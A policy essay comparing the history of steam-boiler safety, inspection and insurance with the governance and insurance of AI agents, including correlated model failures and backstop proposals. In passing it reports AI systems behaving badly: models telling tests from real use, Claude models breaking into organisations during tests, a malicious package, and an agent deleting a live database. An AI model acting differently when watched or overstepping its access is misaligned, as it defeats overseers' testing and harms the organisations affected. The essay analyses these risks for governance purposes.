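Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all work for AIUC, argue that insurers can make AI safer faster than governments can. Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that an insurer keeps the money it saves by preventing losses and wins customers by cutting premiums. It may also gain from precautions that its customers would not take for themselves. For example, a homeowner ignores the danger a fire poses to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street would have to pay for their losses too.

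Trout and colleagues give several examples of insurers working to reduce risk. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and later paid for car crash tests. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records and worked out safer practices, and the insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted them. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although monitoring equipment also improved over those years. Their report mentions steam boilers only as a hazard that needed new kinds of cover, although boiler insurers spent much of their premiums on inspection.

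*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) replies that people made the same prediction about cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market, expecting insurers to find out which defences worked and reward firms for using them. The market grew, but insurers mostly based premiums on a firm's revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security often paid no less.

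### What cyber insurance shows about AI

Cyber insurers lacked reliable data on losses because firms did not have to report most attacks and attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same trouble with AI, because firms can hide most failures. They expect insurers to find some risks hard to model, such as agents that place unwanted orders.

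Trout answers that every new risk starts without data, and that insurers can test an AI system by attacking it, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had little data but estimated one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, which proved far closer to the actual rate than a government estimate of one in 20,000. But reactor designs were fairly stable, as Reddy points out in an essay on the nuclear scheme, while Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. That would be an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Insurers can repeat tests as agents change, but the tests measure how often an agent fails under test conditions, not what the failures will cost.

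AIUC has tried to estimate the trend in incidents from public data on AI of all kinds. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of incidents doubled each year, quadrupling overall, while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent. AIUC calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and unreported incidents could change the result in either direction.

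Insurers also found it hard to check their customers' security. They relied on long questionnaires. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, even if some old accounts lacked it. Insurers that asked for more risked losing customers to less demanding rivals.

Cyber insurers have improved since. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require some defences. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff's account is therefore too pessimistic about cyber insurance today, but the improvement took about twenty years. AIUC's quarterly tests avoid the weakness of questionnaires from the start, provided competition does not force AIUC to relax them.

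Insurance can also make customers less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout concedes the danger but argues that insurers can more than offset it by monitoring customers and making them bear part of each loss. In one American study, drivers who chose to let insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer, though they were already safer than average. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that cover for small, frequent spills had little benefit and sometimes made things worse, while cover for catastrophic spills reduced harm.

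This weakens the claim that insurers will regulate agents. By Trout's own account, insurers make little effort with small businesses and give far more attention to policies above about $100 million. The largest agent policies are half that size. For the same reason, some British boiler insurers skipped inspections when an owner had bought very little cover. Trout argues that even crude premiums discourage risky activity because they rise with a firm's size. But a premium based on revenue would not rise if the furniture maker gave its agent more power, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to track how much AI each customer uses.

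Liability insurers can also cut their losses without preventing any harm. Schwarcz and Wolff describe cyber insurers sending in lawyers who kept investigators' findings out of written records so that victims could not use them in court. Trout accepts this evidence and proposes clearer, stricter liability, which would leave lawyers less to argue about. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance probably will not work without liability. The contract caps create a similar problem for agents. A developer that rarely pays for its model's mistakes has little need to insure against them, so insurers have little influence over the company best placed to fix the model.

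Both sides want governments to make companies report incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory audits and tests. Trout places most hope in a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, through which the few leading AI developers would cover one another against catastrophes. Nuclear operators have such a mutual, which charges safer plants lower premiums. The plan may suit those developers, but it would not cover the many firms that use their models.

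### Many losses at once

An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. It expects 100 losses a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost never see more than about 130, so $13 million in premiums would nearly always cover them.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and a fault in it hits them all at the same time about once a century. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but in the year it happens the insurer owes $1 billion, or 77 years of premiums.

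Cyber insurers face a similar danger because many customers use the same operating systems and cloud providers. Many insurers exclude some catastrophes and limit how much cover they sell. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk, including the test for the size of the largest possible loss. AI developers also struggle to buy enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

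### Proposals for a federal backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a government backstop for AI catastrophes too large for private insurers. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable by dividing the cost of an accident into layers. Each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the government is the backstop for costs beyond both. Trout and colleagues outline an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

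The order of the layers is meant to limit moral hazard. If companies pay before the government does, they still have a reason to prevent accidents, and a shared pool gives each of them a reason to watch the others. The report on agents warns that the American terrorism insurance scheme, set up after the attacks of September 2001, works in practice as a subsidy.

Nuclear power had about a hundred reactors at known sites and one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of firms. The law would have to define which losses belonged to the same event. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses.

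CSIS would therefore set up its proposed incident database before the backstop. Companies could report routine incidents anonymously and get some protection from penalties in return. A new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. State regulators would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London began requiring such statements for cyber risks in 2019. CSIS also supports licensed verifiers, an idea developed by Fathom, the non-profit that paid for the CSIS report.

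The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But it could still have a cost, since developers and insurers might take more risk if they expected the government to cover the worst losses. A backstop would also do nothing for the furniture maker, whose $44,000 loss is far below the point at which even the industry pool would begin to pay.

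## Where the comparison between boilers and AI agents holds and where it fails

The comparison between boilers and software is older than AI agents. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson drew six parallels between the two and warned engineers who were putting computers in charge of dangerous machines such as nuclear reactors and radiation therapy equipment. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

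| Steam boilers | Software in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Boilers improved more slowly than the engines they supplied | Software engineering improved more slowly than hardware |
| Engineers did not know why boilers exploded | Engineers had tested few of their own methods |
| Safety devices relied on wrong ideas about explosions | Safety techniques relied on untested ideas about programming errors |
| Designers ignored how owners and attendants behaved | Designers ignored how organisations used software |
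| Attendants took most of the blame | Operators took most of the blame |
| Many boiler engineers had little training | Many people writing safety-critical software had little training |

Leveson advised engineers to keep safety software simple enough to check. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, had won a licence for a reactor shutdown system of about 6,000 lines of code. The system planned for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines. It also ran the reactor's ordinary controls, although a safety device should be independent of the equipment it protects. Leveson also wanted physical backups. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had replaced its hardware safety locks with software, and restored hardware locks only after seven accidents involving massive overdoses.

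This advice applies well to agents. If a bank's payment system caps what an agent can pay, the cap works whatever the model does, much as the French locked valve worked whatever the stoker did.

Leveson distrusted standards that prescribed one method, because engineers had rarely tested whether the methods worked. She preferred general criteria and competent developers. She also warned that a badly written standard could shift responsibility from manufacturers to government agencies, which had less control over the product.

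Her history needs some correction. She credits high standards enforced in the late nineteenth century for Britain having only 14 boiler deaths in 1905, when the United States had 383. But Parliament did not require examinations of factory boilers until 1902, and British deaths had already fallen by more than half by the early 1880s. Insurers probably deserve some of the credit, but she mentions them only in the American case.

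The Franklin Institute had disproved the main myths about boiler explosions by 1836, and the steamboat explosion rate fell by 72 percent in 1853, when federal inspectors began testing boilers. This contradicts the claim in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) that steamboat accidents stayed common until engineers understood how boilers exploded, almost a century after the first explosions. The drop is mildly encouraging for AI agents because the inspectors' hydrostatic test was crude, so simple checks may prevent many failures before anyone fully understands them.

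### Lindsey's lessons from the steamboat laws

Keith Lindsey, a law student, wrote *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* about SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models assess the models' risks. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Lindsey faults the 1838 Act for its vague standards and the 1852 Act for relying on local enforcement. He prefers the 1871 Act, which created a central authority and began to regulate how owners used their boats, for example by letting inspectors limit passenger numbers. He concludes that AI regulators need technical expertise, central oversight and rules they can revise, and that the rules should cover the use of AI as well as its development.

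Detailed rules can be hard to adapt, as Lindsey's other main example shows. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law with traction engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but it still applied to light motor cars in the 1890s. The American steamboat service avoided this problem after 1871 because its supervising inspectors could revise the technical rules every year.

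Lindsey presents the Steamboat Acts as regulation that failed to prevent harm. He grants that the 1852 Act "undoubtedly helped" but gives no accident rates. Langlois and colleagues estimated that it cut the explosion rate by about 65 percent. This was 18 years before the central service existed, so a yearly test against a fixed pressure probably did more than central control. However, their figures stop in 1860 and don't cover the effect of the 1871 Act.

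He also leaves out insurers and factory boilers. Agents are more like factory boilers than steamboats, because they belong to many private owners and no single authority can withdraw their licences. For factory boilers, the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler did much of the work that federal inspectors did for steamboats.

### The popular version of the argument

Other writers make the simpler argument that codes, inspection and insurance made boilers safe and so can make AI safe too. The flyingpenguin blog post *No Brakes, No Speed* adds that steam power spread after the boiler code because factory owners could then trust boilers they had not built. But Britain already had about 90,000 boilers in the 1860s, and American factories had used steam for decades before the common code of 1914. The post also cites the low failure rate of Hartford's inspected boilers, but Hartford insured only boilers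 in good repair.

Hartford had inspected the Brockton boiler for years before it exploded in 1905, but no known test could have found the crack. *The Crack You Cannot See*, an essay on AI governance, wrongly blames the explosion on the lack of an inspection system, but its practical advice is better. It urges organisations to discover an AI system's mistakes sooner.

Whether the history of boilers is a good guide to agents depends on several conditions that helped or hindered boiler safety.

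### Failures that nobody notices

When a boiler exploded in a mill, everyone there knew where it had happened and who owned the boiler, whereas an AI agent can do damage without anyone noticing. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into during tests noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

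Public records give a distorted picture of agent failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system had taken action, and 81 of these, or 24 percent, caused real harm. The true share of failures that cause harm is probably lower, because harmful failures are more likely to become public. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that general incident databases capture dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database, and miss subtler failures that companies discover internally.

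The registry also suggests that security tests cover too narrow a range of failures. It contains 92 safety failures that happened without an attacker, while an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents.

Once someone notices a failure, an agent can be easier to investigate than a boiler. An explosion often destroyed the evidence and killed the witnesses, but software can record each action as it happens. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and deployers to keep activity logs and information about an agent's tools for investigators. But Staufer and colleagues found that only 10 of their 30 agents gave users a detailed record of actions, while 12 had no usage monitoring or only warned users who reached a limit. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), there is also no standard for reporting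 security incidents that involve agents, whereas British boiler owners had a set form from 1882.

Hidden failures make it harder for safety to keep pace, however an agent is deployed. The problem is smallest when a developer hosts the agent and can search the records. It is worst when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because there may be no log outside that computer.

### Steel, rust and model updates

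Iron and steel follow stable physical laws, so engineers could use the same stress formula for every boiler. Nobody has a comparable formula for how likely an agent is to misuse a tool, so testers have to estimate that probability from trials.

Most boilers also deteriorated slowly. If rust removed a hundredth of an inch a year from a plate three-eighths of an inch thick, the plate would take nearly 19 years to lose half its thickness, giving a yearly inspector 18 chances to notice. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, between two rounds of outside testing. Trout and colleagues, who recommend electrical safety standards as a precedent, acknowledge that companies modify agents much faster than electrical appliances, so standards for agents will need far more frequent updates.

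Inspectors could not see lap-seam cracks, however slowly they grew, so Massachusetts restricted the use of lap seams. The equivalent for AI agents would be to withhold a power, such as deleting backups, if no test can show that the agent will use it safely.

Sudden changes make it harder to keep pace mainly for businesses that build on a developer's model, since they may not control when the model changes. An open-weight model is more like a boiler in this respect, because the downloaded files stay the same until the user replaces them.

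A boiler also behaved the same way whether or not an inspector was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models, by contrast, increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This makes a good test result less reassuring for every kind of agent.

### Copies that fail together

Thousands of boilers shared weaknesses, such as lap seams or long tubes without strengthening rings, but each deteriorated at its own pace, so they burst years apart, whereas copies of one AI model can all receive the same misleading input on the same day. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this makes using several agents a weaker safeguard. If the agents share a model, one unusual input can mislead them all, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

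Leveson criticised a similar practice in 1992. Aircraft software developers had separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the answer, assuming that the versions would fail independently. Experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, worked out how much protection extra agents provide. They studied AI traders and separated each trader's action into a part that pushed the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. Across N agents, the variance of the average remainder is:

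variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N towards zero but leaves ρσ² unchanged.

The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. By the formula, the average of ten such agents would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.0021 if the agents were independent. More capable models were more correlated with each other, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Changing suppliers may therefore give a deployer little protection.

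This evidence is limited because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, so agreement does not always mean a shared mistake.

The effect of this agreement depended on the information the agents had. In a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the fair-value figure was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

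Two other papers report correlated errors outside trading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of the correlation arises because the study measures error as the forecast minus the actual outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites better evidence from two 2025 studies, in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

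Correlated failures make keeping pace harder for every kind of agent, and they can leave an insurer with many claims at once. A second agent is a weak check on the first if their models are similar. A person or a fixed spending limit is more likely to catch errors that both agents miss.

### Correcting every copy at once

Reliance on a few models also has advantages. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can focus on a handful of models, because nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini. A developer can also correct a hosted model for all its customers in one release.

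Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, the day it began its review and found suspicious records. No boiler maker could stop all its boilers at once. Even for a remedy as simple as fitting strengthening rings, the Manchester association had to persuade owners one at a time.

Even a quick central response can come too late. PyPI, the public software library, automatically removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

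A developer controls only part of the risk, because it can retrain the model but the deployer often decides which tools and accounts an agent may use. A faulty update can also reach every customer at once, whereas a bad batch of iron affected only the boilers made from it.

Open-weight models are the main exception to central correction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that their risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases the files, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. An older estimate from Epoch AI put open-weight models about three months behind the most capable models on average. If the gap is still that small, a dangerous ability that developers restrict in their own products may soon appear in files that nobody can recall.

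The greatest advantage hosted agents have over boilers is that their developer can correct them centrally, which makes keeping pace easier. This helps less when a business builds an agent on a hosted model, because the developer cannot correct the business's own settings. It offers almost no help with open-weight models.

### Decades then, months now

A mill owner who wanted steam power had to buy a boiler, transport it and build a furnace under it, but a firm can start using a ready-made agent by opening an account. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, though very unevenly. In some countries more than half the population uses it, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10 percent does. Agents may be spreading more slowly than AI in general. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of smaller organisations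 scaling up agents did not change in a year.

The faster use grows, the faster the accident rate must fall to keep the number of accidents from rising. Steamboat travel on the western rivers grew by about 15 percent a year between 1825 and 1852, so the explosion rate would have had to fall by about 13 percent a year. AIUC's index of AI use grew 4.5-fold a year, so the incident rate would have had to fall by 78 percent a year. It fell by only about 56 percent a year, according to AIUC's noisy figures.

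Rapid adoption also produces evidence quickly if somebody collects it. Marten's list of 1,046 boiler explosions covered more than sixty years, while a rare fault in a popular agent could appear many times in a week. On balance, though, rapid adoption makes it harder for safety practices to keep pace with all agents, especially ready-made ones that need little setup.

### A hypothetical coverage calculation

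A few developers supply most of the models, so governments could check those developers strictly and leave everyone else alone. The coverage formula, which weights the failure rates of checked and unchecked units by their shares, gives an idea of how much this might achieve. The failure rates and shares below are hypothetical because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose unchecked agents have 10 serious failures per million tasks, and strict checks on developers reduce this to 2 for agents using their models. If those models handle 90 percent of all tasks, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10, or 2.8 per million. Inspecting a few companies would then cover a far larger share of tasks than the share of British boilers that insurers had reached by the 1880s, which was half.

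But this assumes that checking the developer prevents every kind of failure equally well. If half of the failures came from deployers' decisions, such as giving an agent too much access, the checks would cut the 5 failures caused by the model to 1 and leave the other 5 unchanged. Agents using checked models would then have a rate of 6, and the overall rate would be 6.4.

Coverage could also shrink. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 3 percent of SB 1047's threshold of computing operations, yet scored higher on one test than leading models released a few months earlier. The Illinois law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If models below such a threshold became more popular, the share of tasks covered might fall to 60 percent.

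| Hypothetical serious failures per million tasks | 90 percent of tasks covered | 60 percent of tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prevent four-fifths of all failures | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Checks prevent four-fifths of model-caused failures only | 6.4 | 7.6 |

All four rates are below 10, but growth in use could soon cancel the improvement. If use grew 4.5-fold a year, the total number of failures would return to its original level in about ten months at a rate of 2.8 and about two months at 7.6. The rates are also averages, so they do not measure the risk of many copies failing on the same day.

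A lighter check that covered every agent and prevented half of all failures would give a rate of 5, lower than three of the four results in the table. But inspectors would have to reach every firm that uses agents, and they would have no practical way to find someone running a downloaded model at home.
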